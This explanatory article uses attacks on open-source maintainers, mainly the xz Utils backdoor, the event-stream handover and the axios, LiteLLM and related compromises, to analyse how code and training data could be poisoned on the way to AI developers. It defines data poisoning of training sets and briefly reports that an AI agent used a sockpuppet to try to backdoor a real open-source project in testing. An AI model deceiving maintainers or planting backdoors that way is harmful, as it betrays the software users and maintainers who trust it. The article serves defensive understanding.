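# Social engineering of open-source maintainers as a model for attacks on AI developers

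## How code and data reach software users and AI models

Social engineering of open-source maintainers is a way of attacking software through the people who approve changes to it. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, reuse and modify. Maintainers have the authority to accept changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into granting access or approval. An attacker who wins over or bypasses a maintainer can place harmful code in a program that other people then choose to install. This is one kind of supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that reaches its victims through software, data or services they already trust.

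In *Wolves in the Repository*, a study of the backdoor an attacker hid in the xz Utils compression library, Przymus and Durieux (2025) cite an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. Small teams or single volunteers maintain some of the most widely used components, often alongside a full-time job.

An AI developer is an organisation or open-source project that builds AI models or the software for training and running them. AI developers use the same open-source components as everyone else. They also take in very large quantities of outside text, code and human judgements, because their models learn from this material. Attacks on maintainers may therefore be a useful or misleading model for attacks on AI developers. To judge which, readers need to know how code normally travels from its author to the people who run it.

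### From a stranger's correction to an automatic download

Suppose a programmer uses a small JavaScript library that converts written dates into a standard format, and notices that it rejects 29 February. The programmer has never met the people who run the library. Its code is stored on the hosting site GitHub in a repository, which holds the project's files and their past versions. The programmer makes a personal copy, called a fork, and corrects the mistake there. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, anyone who can read a repository can fork it if its owner allows forking, and needs no permission from the original project to change the fork. This suits open-source projects because newcomers can start work without arranging anything first.

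The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it becomes part of the project. That makes the programmer a contributor, meaning anyone who proposes a change, whether or not they can approve it. Small corrections from unknown people are common in open source. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, recommends pull requests for typos, broken links and obvious errors, and cites research by Igor Steinmacher and colleagues in which 28% of casual contributions were to documentation.

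An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, may have written the correction for the contributor. Agents now start about 40% of pull requests on GitHub, as Constantin reported in *GitHub Universe* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the share at 17% in March 2026 and the number of agent-started requests in September at 110 million. GitHub's activity totals generally combine public and private repositories, so the share among strangers' proposals to open-source projects could be well above or below 40%.

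A maintainer of the date library opens the pull request. The page shows the contributor's explanation and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, known as a diff. It also shows the results of automated checks, which may include tests, trial builds and scans for known kinds of flaw. The maintainer can ask for changes, decline the proposal or approve it. Often the proposal gets no response. Open Source Guides warns that many projects have more incoming requests than people to deal with them. The maintainer usually knows the contributor only by an account name and some public history.

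If the maintainer approves the change, the next step is to merge it into the project's main code. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* states that anyone with push access to the repository can complete a merge, and that a project can have GitHub merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the requirements. The project chooses those requirements, and GitHub's *About pull requests* gives required reviews and checks as examples. A person who can add code to a project directly, without another person's approval, has commit rights. A large project can require even its senior people to get a second approval, but a project with one maintainer has nobody else to ask.

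Most of the library's users install a package, the form in which the project distributes its software, rather than code from the repository, so a merged change does not reach them until it is released in a package. The build and release pipeline is the set of automated steps that test, package, sign and publish the software. In SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting these steps, the build is a process that turns source code and other inputs into a package. It may run on a hosted service that many projects share or on one person's workstation.

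For a small JavaScript library, the build may do almost nothing, and the package will closely match the repository, but in other projects the build does much more. Przymus and Durieux note that a release package normally differs from the repository because of the tools that projects use to simplify repackaging. A reviewer who has read the whole repository may therefore not have read everything that users will install. One response to this gap is a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Users can use it to check that the package came from the expected repository and build service. The attestation does not assess the code itself, so if a maintainer approved a bad change, an uncompromised build service will still package it and sign an accurate record of the build.

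The pipeline then publishes the package to a registry. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes registries as platforms where developers publish and share packages, usually one for each programming language, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In SLSA's model, a registry links each package name to particular files, and publishing means registering new files under that name. The files of a given version stay fixed, but the name can later deliver a newer version. In practice, people who use the date library rely on its name, so whoever can publish under that name decides what they receive.

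On npm, a new version of a package is normally available as soon as it is published. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (May 2026) announced an option to send new versions to a queue, where a maintainer must approve each one with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it. Projects must change their release settings to use the queue.

The corrected library now spreads without further effort from anyone who worked on it. Programs list their dependencies, which are other pieces of software they need and which are usually downloaded automatically from a package registry. Suppose a hotel's booking site depends on a calendar component, which depends on the date library. When the hotel's programmers build the site, a tool called a package manager fetches the calendar component and then the date library. The date library is a transitive dependency, meaning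 a dependency of a dependency, and the programmers may never have heard of it. *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025) concludes that developers often run code they have never reviewed, from maintainers they have never vetted.

How soon the hotel gets the correction depends on its settings. If they accept any compatible newer version, the next build can include the correction without a human decision. If they fix an exact version, a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot can detect the new release and open a pull request proposing the update. A malicious change can spread through the same links as a correction. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier findings that compromising one popular package could affect thousands of downstream projects.

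*2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the supply-chain security vendor Sonatype, counts 9.8 trillion downloads from four large registries in 2025, including 7.97 trillion from npm. The count doesn't measure how many people use open source, because automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly. In one snapshot of Maven Central, the main registry for Java, three cloud providers accounted for more than 86% of downloads. The figures are better evidence that people are rarely watching when packages are downloaded.

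### Where an AI developer sits

AI developers receive software through this chain. Their engineers write much of their code in Python, and each training or serving system depends on many packages, which depend on others in turn. Downloads from PyPI grew by about 51% in 2025, to roughly 805 billion, and Sonatype links the growth to AI and cloud work. AI developers also download finished models and datasets that others have published. At a 2025 meeting of software-security practitioners, one participant said that AI models can be hard to manage because they may use other AI models (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025).

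The same organisation can also be in the position of the date library's maintainers. Many AI developers keep some of their code in public repositories, and some accept changes there from outsiders. OpenAI's *Open source* lists the command-line version of Codex, the company's coding agent, as open source, along with a development kit and a collection of reusable skills. The web version and the extension for code editors are closed. Although the command-line code is public, the Codex repository accepts only bug reports and feature requests from outsiders, not pull requests.

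Most of what makes a commercial model distinctive is in private code, which staff change. They usually follow what GitHub calls the shared repository model, in which colleagues all have push access to one repository, work on separate branches, and use pull requests to start a review before merging. Outsiders cannot fork a private repository or propose changes to it, so to change the code they need a job or a contract, or control of the account of someone who has one.

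Training data takes a different route, called the training-data pipeline, in which a developer collects and filters text, code and human judgements and uses them to train a model. Automated programs copy some of this material in bulk from public web pages and public code. Paid suppliers provide other material, and may license archives or hire people to write example answers and judge which of two responses is better. The date library could reach an AI developer both as a package that runs on its machines and as text from which a model learns to program.

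A software package does what its code specifies when a computer executes it. A document in a training set instead contributes, along with a vast number of other documents, to many small adjustments of the model's internal numbers, and any effect it has shows up later in how the model behaves. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change that behaviour. The author of a web page submits nothing like a pull request for the AI developer to approve, and may not know that the page has been copied. Because training sets are so large, automatic filters, rather than human readers, do most of the selection.

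### The comparison in five steps

An attack that follows the route of the harmless correction has to accomplish five things:

1. Gain standing, meaning a position from which other people will consider a change or let it through.
2. Get a harmful change approved.
3. Get it released.
4. Have it reach the target.
5. Have it take effect there unnoticed.

These steps can be used to test each route into an AI developer. In the date library, the contributor had little standing and the maintainer had full standing. Approval was the merge, and release was publication on npm, after which the hotel's build system downloaded the new version. The steps fit training data more loosely. Standing might come from running a website that the developer's programs copy, or from a contract to supply human judgements. Approval might only require getting past a filter, and release would be the use of the data in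 a training run.

An AI developer can be the target at any of these steps. An attacker might seek a trusted role with the developer itself, as a contributor to its public code, an employee or a data supplier. Every step then takes place inside or at the edge of the organisation. Or the attacker might complete the first three steps in somebody else's project, so that the AI developer is involved only at the fourth, as one of thousands of downloaders. In that case nobody at the AI developer reviewed the change, and the last relevant decision made there may have been an engineer's choice, years earlier, to use a package that depends on the compromised one. AI developers also publish their own software and models, and a harmful change that gets into these can reach their users.

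SLSA instead groups threats by where they occur. It lists threats to the writing and review of code, the system that stores it, the build, publication, distribution and the user's choice of package, all of which fall within the second, third and fourth steps. It covers the first step much less. Its rules can limit what one insider can do alone, for instance by requiring two people to review a change, but they do not address a producer who sets out to make malicious software, and they leave open how a project should decide whom to trust with approval.

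Attackers deal with that first step in different ways. In earned-trust infiltration, the attacker gains authority in a project by doing useful work under a false identity, then abuses that authority. In an account takeover, the attacker uses a real maintainer's stolen credentials or compromised machine to act as that maintainer. In impersonation, the attacker passes off a person, message or package as one the target already trusts, without having earned trust in the project or taken over an account.

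The choice affects how many of the remaining steps involve another person. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to using an AI agent safely, gives stolen release credentials as one way attackers publish malicious versions of a package. An attacker with these credentials can start at the third step, without opening a pull request that others could read.

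## How an attacker earned a maintainer's trust: the xz Utils case

In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor (a hidden means of access to a computer system) in xz Utils, a compression library included in nearly every Linux system. The attacker started with no stolen credentials and no standing in the project, and so had to take all five steps. Lasse Collin, who had designed the library's file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

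Much of the operation took place on a public mailing list and in a public repository, so people could later reconstruct it almost day by day. The programmer Russ Cox compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) within days of the discovery.

### From a settings file to shared control

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the mailing list a patch (a proposed change sent by email) that added a small file of settings for text editors. A month later Tan sent a second harmless patch, and more followed. Collin merged the first of Tan's changes in February 2022. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky on Securelist, counts over 500 patches by the same account across several projects from early 2022 onwards.

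At this stage Tan did unpaid work for a project that was short of help. Collin came to recognise Tan's name, and Tan built a public history that would reassure anyone who looked it up. Nobody checked who Tan was, which is normal in open source, because demanding identification from everyone who sends in a settings file would soon drive contributors away.

In late April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin had not yet accepted one of Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four others, according to Cox. On 19 May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future, because "my resources are too limited" and something had to change.

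The complaints got harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been fairly limited, "mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He also reminded people that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health in one line, then told him that the community wanted more and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. On 22 June Kumar asked Tan on the list why Tan couldn't commit the waiting patch directly. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

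These messages took very little effort to send, and they gave Tan a case for promotion that seemed to come from dissatisfied users. Nobody asked whether Kumar and Ens had any history with xz or with open source generally, and Collin had no second maintainer, employer or foundation to pass the dispute to.

Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but the emails may only have hurried a decision that Collin was close to making anyway. Collin had raised the idea of a larger role for Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the messages. He gave his own lack of time as the reason, and Tan was providing real help that he needed.

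Tan then gained authority over the project gradually. By September 2022 Tan was telling the mailing list what the next release would contain. In November Collin set up a shared address for bug reports and listed both of them as maintainers in the project's documentation. On 30 December Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the first clear sign in Cox's timeline that Tan had commit rights. Collin made his last release before the attack on 11 January 2023, and Tan built and published version 5.4.2 on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022, so the sources disagree by about three months on when Tan first controlled what users received. On 20 March Tan arranged to receive the reports on xz from Google's automated bug-finding service.

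In exchange for this control, Tan took on chores that a tired maintainer is glad to give up, such as preparing releases and answering questions. Collin kept reviewing Tan's changes through 2023, reworking some and reverting others. This review didn't protect the releases, because nobody else had to approve them or compared the published archive with the repository.

In June 2023 an account under the name Hans Jansen proposed a performance improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Collin reworked the change and Tan merged it. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where Tan could edit it. But Collin, writing as Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that Tan could access only what GitHub hosted, not the original website or Collin's own copy of the repositories.

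### Two releases and a slow login

Tan published the backdoor in xz 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and in 5.6.1 on 9 March. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. The commands went through SSH, the service administrators use to log in to remote machines.

OpenSSH, the program that provides this service, does not itself use xz. But several Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble Linux systems from thousands of separate projects, modify OpenSSH to work with a component called systemd, which depended on xz. OpenSSH's developers had therefore never made any decision about Tan's code. They were in much the same position as the hotel's programmers were with the date library.

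The released archives differed from the public repository. According to Larhzu, Tan created and signed both archives, and the malicious files in the repository were harmless without a further part that was never in the repository. Anyone checking an archive's signature would have found it valid, because Tan was entitled to sign. It would have been more useful for another person to rebuild the archive from the repository and account for every difference, but this is tedious because release archives normally contain extra files.

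For the backdoor to reach servers, distributions had to adopt the new version. Debian, one of the largest, added 5.6.0 to its development branch two days after the release. Tan started emailing a developer of Fedora, another distribution, at about the same time. On 25 March the Hans Jansen account reappeared and asked Debian to take 5.6.1, and within about a day two more unfamiliar accounts had written in support. They presented the update as a fix for an annoying fault, which the backdoor itself had caused. When a Debian contributor objected to the way the update was being handled and asked whether the package's regular maintainer was still active, one of the accounts replied that fixing the fault mattered more than a policy debate. Debian updated on 27 March. Its developers had some doubts about procedure, but no routine that would have led them to distrust a properly signed release from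 a recognised maintainer.

This hurry has two possible explanations. Przymus and Durieux note that major releases of Debian and of Red Hat's commercial Linux were approaching, and that a version that missed them would have had to wait. According to Cox, a developer proposed a change to systemd on 29 February that would have removed its link to xz and apparently defeated the attack. Cox also records speculation by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker learned of the plan and sped up. The systemd developers accepted the change on 5 March as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies.

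Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because logins on his machine were using too much processor time. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, his message to a public security list, reports that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds before the xz update and 0.8 seconds after it. He first suspected a fault in Debian's own package. He alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March and published his findings the next day, nearly five weeks after the first backdoored release.

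By then, Freund wrote, the distributions that had adopted the new versions had mostly done so in pre-release editions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. The attacker completed four of the five steps but failed at the last, which was for the code to run unnoticed. Nobody in the project or at the distributions caught it by reviewing a change or inspecting a release. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, found it because a half-second delay bothered him more than it would most people. Once he was suspicious, he could compare the archive with the repository himself because the project was open source.

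### Counting what Tan did

Przymus and Durieux studied the project's history more systematically. They collected 1,020 commits (individual changes recorded in a repository), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing list messages. They used software to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, tests, documentation and translations. They read the emails, discussions and code reviews themselves and labelled what Tan was doing in each, developing the categories as they read because they had no ready-made ones for this kind of attack. They also checked 62 email addresses against a database of known data breaches.

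The study's main finding is that Tan's role changed over time. In 2022 Tan mostly wrote code. In 2023 Tan did most of the project's maintenance, including translations, the build system and the automated tests, and became its public face, announcing releases and answering users' questions. Tan wrote more code again in early 2024, before the attack. Over the whole period, Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code. That comparison counts lines, so it probably overstates the effort that went into translation files, which are long. Still, it fits the rest of the record. Small corrections to text require little knowledge of the program, attract little scrutiny and keep the contributor visible to the project.

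Moving the project to GitHub was a helpful chore that also gave Tan control. Przymus and Durieux found that Tan had set up the project's organisation and repository there, and so owned them. Tan also put a personal address on the form for reporting problems, where people would have expected Collin's. Each change had an ordinary justification, and many other projects had also moved to GitHub.

The researchers also found that the project became more active as Tan gained trust. Eight new people joined a mailing list that had previously had 29 active members, and six of the eight were active only in that period. Collin thanked contributors in 65 commits, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Some of the newcomers were presumably ordinary users who had noticed that xz was active again, but the counts don't distinguish them from invented ones. Whether or not the newcomers were real, the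 project would have looked healthier to Collin with Tan involved.

Collin had to go back through almost three years of Tan's work to establish that only eight commits were malicious. Przymus and Durieux conclude that even in hindsight it is hard to tell Tan's record from that of an enthusiastic newcomer, and their evidence supports them. But they had only public records, including just part of the project's chat history, and no private messages. Collin's own emails repeatedly mention that Tan was helping off the mailing list, so the conversations that did most to win his trust may well be among those that nobody else has seen. Przymus and Durieux also knew about the attack when they labelled the messages, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their reading.

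### Who ran the accounts

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. As of its last update in July 2026, *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, describes the operator as unidentified and argues that this may never change.

Most accounts of the case treat Kumar, Ens and Jansen as sockpuppets, false identities that made support for Tan look independent. The evidence is circumstantial, but there is a fair amount of it. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Most people who have used an address for a few years have left some trace. Securelist points to similar patterns in the addresses and similar mistakes in the English. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the encryption keys for some of the accounts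 dated from the day of the first post or a few days earlier, though a user can replace the key on an older account.

A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the accounts fitted the usual pattern of sockpuppets, but that coincidence was also possible. Przymus and Durieux found accounts with similarly narrow bursts of activity but no direct links between them. The case against Jansen rests largely on timing, because the account supplied a change the backdoor needed, disappeared for nine months and came back to promote the backdoored release. But Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original change was a genuine improvement.

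It is also unclear whether Tan was one person. Analysts at Securelist noticed that the malicious commits came at hours when Tan did not usually work. They offered three explanations, all of which they labelled speculation: a small team ran the operation, one person ran all the identities, or Tan was a real contributor who earned the position honestly and was recruited or manipulated by someone else in early 2024. If the third is right, the complaints of 2022 were a coincidence, and Tan did not earn trust in order to infiltrate the project.

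Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for signs that a second person had written some of Tan's text on GitHub. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and sentiment, and had an algorithm sort the texts into groups. The texts separated most cleanly into two groups, one common in early 2023 and again around the time of the backdoor, and the other dominant from the middle of 2023. This is weak evidence for two people, because the algorithm produces however many groups the researcher asks for, and one person's writing also varies with subject and mood. Welsh and colleagues also point out that Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours, which weakens the argument from timing.

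Freund also considered whether an outsider had compromised Tan's computer, but thought it less likely because Tan had spent weeks on various mailing lists discussing supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects.

If Kumar and Ens were working with Tan, the plan existed by the spring of 2022, so Tan cannot have been recruited or compromised later. The evidence that Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets is stronger than any evidence that they were real users, so the best explanation is still that Tan earned the maintainer's trust in order to infiltrate the project. It is not known how many people took part or who they worked for.

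### Handovers and attempted takeovers elsewhere

Cox describes the xz backdoor as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as serious, because a smaller attack that exploited a maintainer's trust had succeeded in 2018. Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week, but no longer used it. A stranger emailed him offering to maintain it, and Tarr agreed. The new maintainer made some ordinary changes and then added a dependency. That dependency later carried code meant to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program, and no one noticed for weeks.

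Tarr's successor needed and earned far less trust than Tan did. There was no long apprenticeship and no known series of complaints. A maintainer who has lost interest in a package has little reason to vet someone who offers to take it over. In both cases the attacker relieved the maintainer of unpaid work and gained the right to publish, and nobody else had to agree. Someone reading only the main repository would have missed the decisive part of either attack. The main difference is that Tarr left and Collin stayed. Collin was an experienced maintainer and read the code for two more years, but the xz backdoor was still released.

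On 15 April 2024, less than three weeks after Freund's announcement, two open-source foundations warned that other projects might be facing the same kind of attack. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The sender or senders urged the foundation to update one of its projects to address critical vulnerabilities, without naming any, and wanted to become maintainers of that project despite having done little for it. The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects it did not host, and told those projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

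These failed attempts resemble the pressure on Collin, but the senders had not first earned trust by contributing work. The emails went to an organisation with policies on who could become a maintainer and several people who could compare the messages, whereas Collin had to judge Kumar and Ens by himself while feeling guilty about the backlog. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate, since such attacks exploit a sense of duty. They do not report who sent the emails or show that the senders intended to insert malicious code. Ambitious or naive volunteers also write pushy messages, though the near-identical texts under several names make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

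An older case came to light in the same way. Willison (2024) quotes Hans-Christoph Steiner of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, who recalled a new contributor offering to improve the search function a few years earlier. Users had often asked for this, but the maintainers had not had time to do it. Other unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to accept the change. The code turned out to contain a flaw that would have let outsiders tamper with the database. Steiner regarded the incident as an attempted attack. Beginners often make the same mistake, so it is the pressure from the other accounts that makes the incident suspicious.

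### How common earned-trust infiltration is

There is no good estimate of how often this happens, because researchers can count only discovered operations. Event-stream and xz Utils are the best-documented successes. Two known cases would suggest about four in total if outsiders discover half of all such operations, or about forty if they discover one in twenty. Nobody has measured that fraction, but it may not be high, since Freund found the xz backdoor because it was slow, and a slightly faster one might have lasted much longer.

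Some infiltrations would also be impossible to count, even in principle, because a person who has earned commit rights under a false name and not yet abused them looks exactly like a good contributor, as Tan did for more than two years.

Steiner's story had apparently attracted little notice until the xz discovery gave people a reason to retell it, which suggests that other maintainers have similar experiences they never reported. But people who know the pattern will also see it in ordinary impatience, so some of the reports that followed xz may be false alarms. Securelist's analysts expected more incidents like xz to emerge within months. Suspicious emails are much easier to find than confirmed infiltrations, because an infiltration normally can't be confirmed until the attacker goes through with the attack.

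The best argument that the method is rare is the effort it takes. Whoever ran Tan spent about two years and five months on xz and lost everything within days. An attacker who only wants to steal passwords or cryptocurrency has quicker options. Attackers compromised the JavaScript package axios, for example, by deceiving a maintainer without first earning a place in the project. Earning trust makes more sense for attackers who want lasting, selective access to valuable machines and can wait for it, and there are fewer of them. But much of Tan's time went into routine work, which one operator could do for several projects at once. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make a believable record of contributions easier to produce, and an AI agent has since used a sockpuppet against a real project, as reported in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project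 in Testing* (2026).

Recent incidents do little to show how common earned-trust attacks are. Two compromises from the autumn of 2026 began with the hijacked accounts of genuine developers, not with an attacker who had earned a maintainer's trust. *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026), from the software security company Socket, traced malicious releases of two related programs to compromised maintainer accounts. Kovacs's *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (2026) reported that an attacker had used a developer's GitHub account to replace the released files of a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud. Researchers believe that account had been compromised since March, about seven months before the report, so attackers who hijack accounts can be patient too. Investigators can confirm this kind of attack fairly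 quickly, because a real developer can come forward and say that somebody else made the release. Nobody can do that for an invented person, so confirmed cases from 2025 and 2026 will tend to understate the share of earned-trust attacks.

One defence is to look for infiltrators before they attack. Ruby Nealon, a security engineer at GitLab, tried this with public data in *Beneath the Mask* (2025). She took xz and 19 other projects that systemd depends on in some way, loaded their commits, pull requests and discussions into a database built for tracing relationships, and searched for two kinds of unusual contributor.

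Nealon first searched for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. Nealon kept those who had done so within 24 months of their first contribution, then removed people who had first contributed more than four years ago and those whose dates made no sense. Four people remained, including Tan, who made the first such merge after ten months and 24 in total. Another of the four looked worse on both measures, with a first unreviewed merge after two months and 43 in total. That person had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer face to face.

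The second search was for people who had written a large share of a project's commits during a small part of its history. Tan had written 17.4% of the commits in xz over 12.5% of its lifetime. With looser limits of more than 5% of the commits and less than 20% of the lifetime, and the same four-year cut-off, this search also returned four people, including Tan. Together, the two searches flagged Tan and five others. Nealon investigated the five, using evidence such as company email addresses and official maintainer lists, and judged them all legitimate.

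Nealon considers both searches viable signals for further investigation. Finding Tan shows that the searches work as written, but it is little evidence that they would find a different attacker, because she had drawn the criteria from published descriptions of Tan's behaviour and the data contained no second known infiltrator to test them on. She had also chosen the sample because it contained xz, so one attacker among roughly 2,000 people is not an estimate of how common attackers are.

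The number of false alarms is more informative. The search flagged five innocent people in 19 comparison projects, or about one for every four projects. If that rate held elsewhere, searching a thousand similar projects would flag about 260 innocent people, along with any real infiltrators who resembled Tan. Investigators could clear many of the innocent people in a few minutes, as Nealon did. The difficult cases would be volunteers who have no employer to vouch for them and contribute under a pseudonym for good reasons. Nealon warns against presuming that they are malicious.

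## Attacks that deceive or bypass maintainers without earning trust

Nealon's searches would not have flagged anyone before the compromise of axios in March 2026, because the attacker never contributed to the project. Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send and receive data over the web. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a review for Google of recent supply-chain attacks, puts axios's downloads at over 100 million a week. The attackers in several other large compromises of 2026 also needed no record of useful work.

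### A staged meeting with the axios maintainer

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, described the attack in a post-mortem on GitHub. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, copied the main parts to a public security mailing list. About two weeks before the malicious releases, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The impersonator had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding, and invited Saayman to a Slack workspace where people appeared to be sharing the company's LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles for the company's staff and for other open-source maintainers, which Saayman now presumes were fake.

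The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which a group of people seemed to be attending. When Saayman joined, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a program that let the attackers control his computer remotely. They used it to get his npm credentials.

Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, calls this a very effective scam. He says he often has to install meeting software at the last moment himself, and clicks yes to everything to avoid being late. Saayman's attackers spent two weeks appearing respectable and then needed him to be in a hurry for a few minutes, whereas Kumar and Ens had spent about two months exploiting Collin's guilt over his backlog.

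United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* recounts that Saayman was puzzled at first, because he had two-factor login "on practically everything". Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and mainly protects against someone who has stolen a password. It helps much less when an intruder controls a computer where the owner has already logged in, or finds a token stored there (a string of characters that a program can present instead of logging in).

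The attacker published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second at about 01:00. Around the same time, outsiders noticed and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. According to Datadog Security Labs, a second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, could not lock the attacker out because Saayman's account had higher permissions. DigitalBrainJS instead told the community about the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes after the first was published. Unlike Collin, Saayman had a second maintainer, who acted within about 40 minutes of the first warnings but lacked the authority to end the attack.

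Axios gets about 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been repeats or older versions, but even a small share could have put the malware on many machines. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

They attribute the attack to a North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and used to call UNC1069. Amazon attributes it with medium confidence to Sapphire Sleet, also a name for a North Korean group, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*. Security companies keep their own lists of groups, so the different names don't necessarily mean that Google and Amazon disagree.

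Amazon also links the group to the earlier compromises of three npm packages, typo-crypto in March 2025 and debug and chalk in September 2025, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says*. The debug and chalk attack also started with a trusted maintainer's compromised credentials, according to AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm*. The attacks continued after axios. In June, Palmer (2026) reported in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* that Microsoft had linked Sapphire Sleet to an attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI applications. In August, Arghire (2026) reported the compromise of arrayref, a popular Rust package, in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*.

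### Approaches to other maintainers

*Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*, from Help Net Security, reports that the security company Socket learned the campaign against Saayman had also targeted many other maintainers of packages for npm and Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside web browsers. The attackers posed as company owners, recruiters or podcast hosts, then offered a supposed update or fix for video-call software. They got Pelle Wessman, a maintainer of the testing tool Mocha, to download malware. Matteo Collina nearly fell for a Slack message on 2 April. The attackers also approached the creators of the widely used packages dotenv and Lodash, and Socket's own chief executive, Feross Aboukhadijeh, who called this kind of targeting the "new normal". Help Net Security does not report that any of these other approaches led to a malicious release.

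On 7 April 2026 Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warned developers about impersonation on Slack. Solar Designer (2026) forwarded the warning to the same public mailing list in *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack*. The attacker posed as a well-known community leader at the Linux Foundation, a large open-source organisation, and sent the target a link to a false login page. The page prompted the target to enter credentials and then to install a malicious file. Robinson advised developers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel they already knew. He didn't say who was responsible or connect the campaign to axios, and he described only one incident, so the size of the campaign is unclear.

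The people who emailed the OpenJS Foundation in 2024 asked to become maintainers, so the foundation could apply its policy and refuse. In 2026 the attackers approached existing maintainers with requests unrelated to their projects, such as an invitation to a podcast, so a policy on whom to promote did not apply.

### Stolen keys and misused automation

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM and TanStack didn't have to persuade any maintainers. LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that the project's build and release pipeline ran automatically. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and ran it in an environment that also held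 the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. They put no malicious code in LiteLLM's main repository, so nobody could have caught the attack by reviewing changes there.

Like the hotel, LiteLLM automatically ran someone else's compromised software. It then distributed compromised software to its own users, as the date library had.

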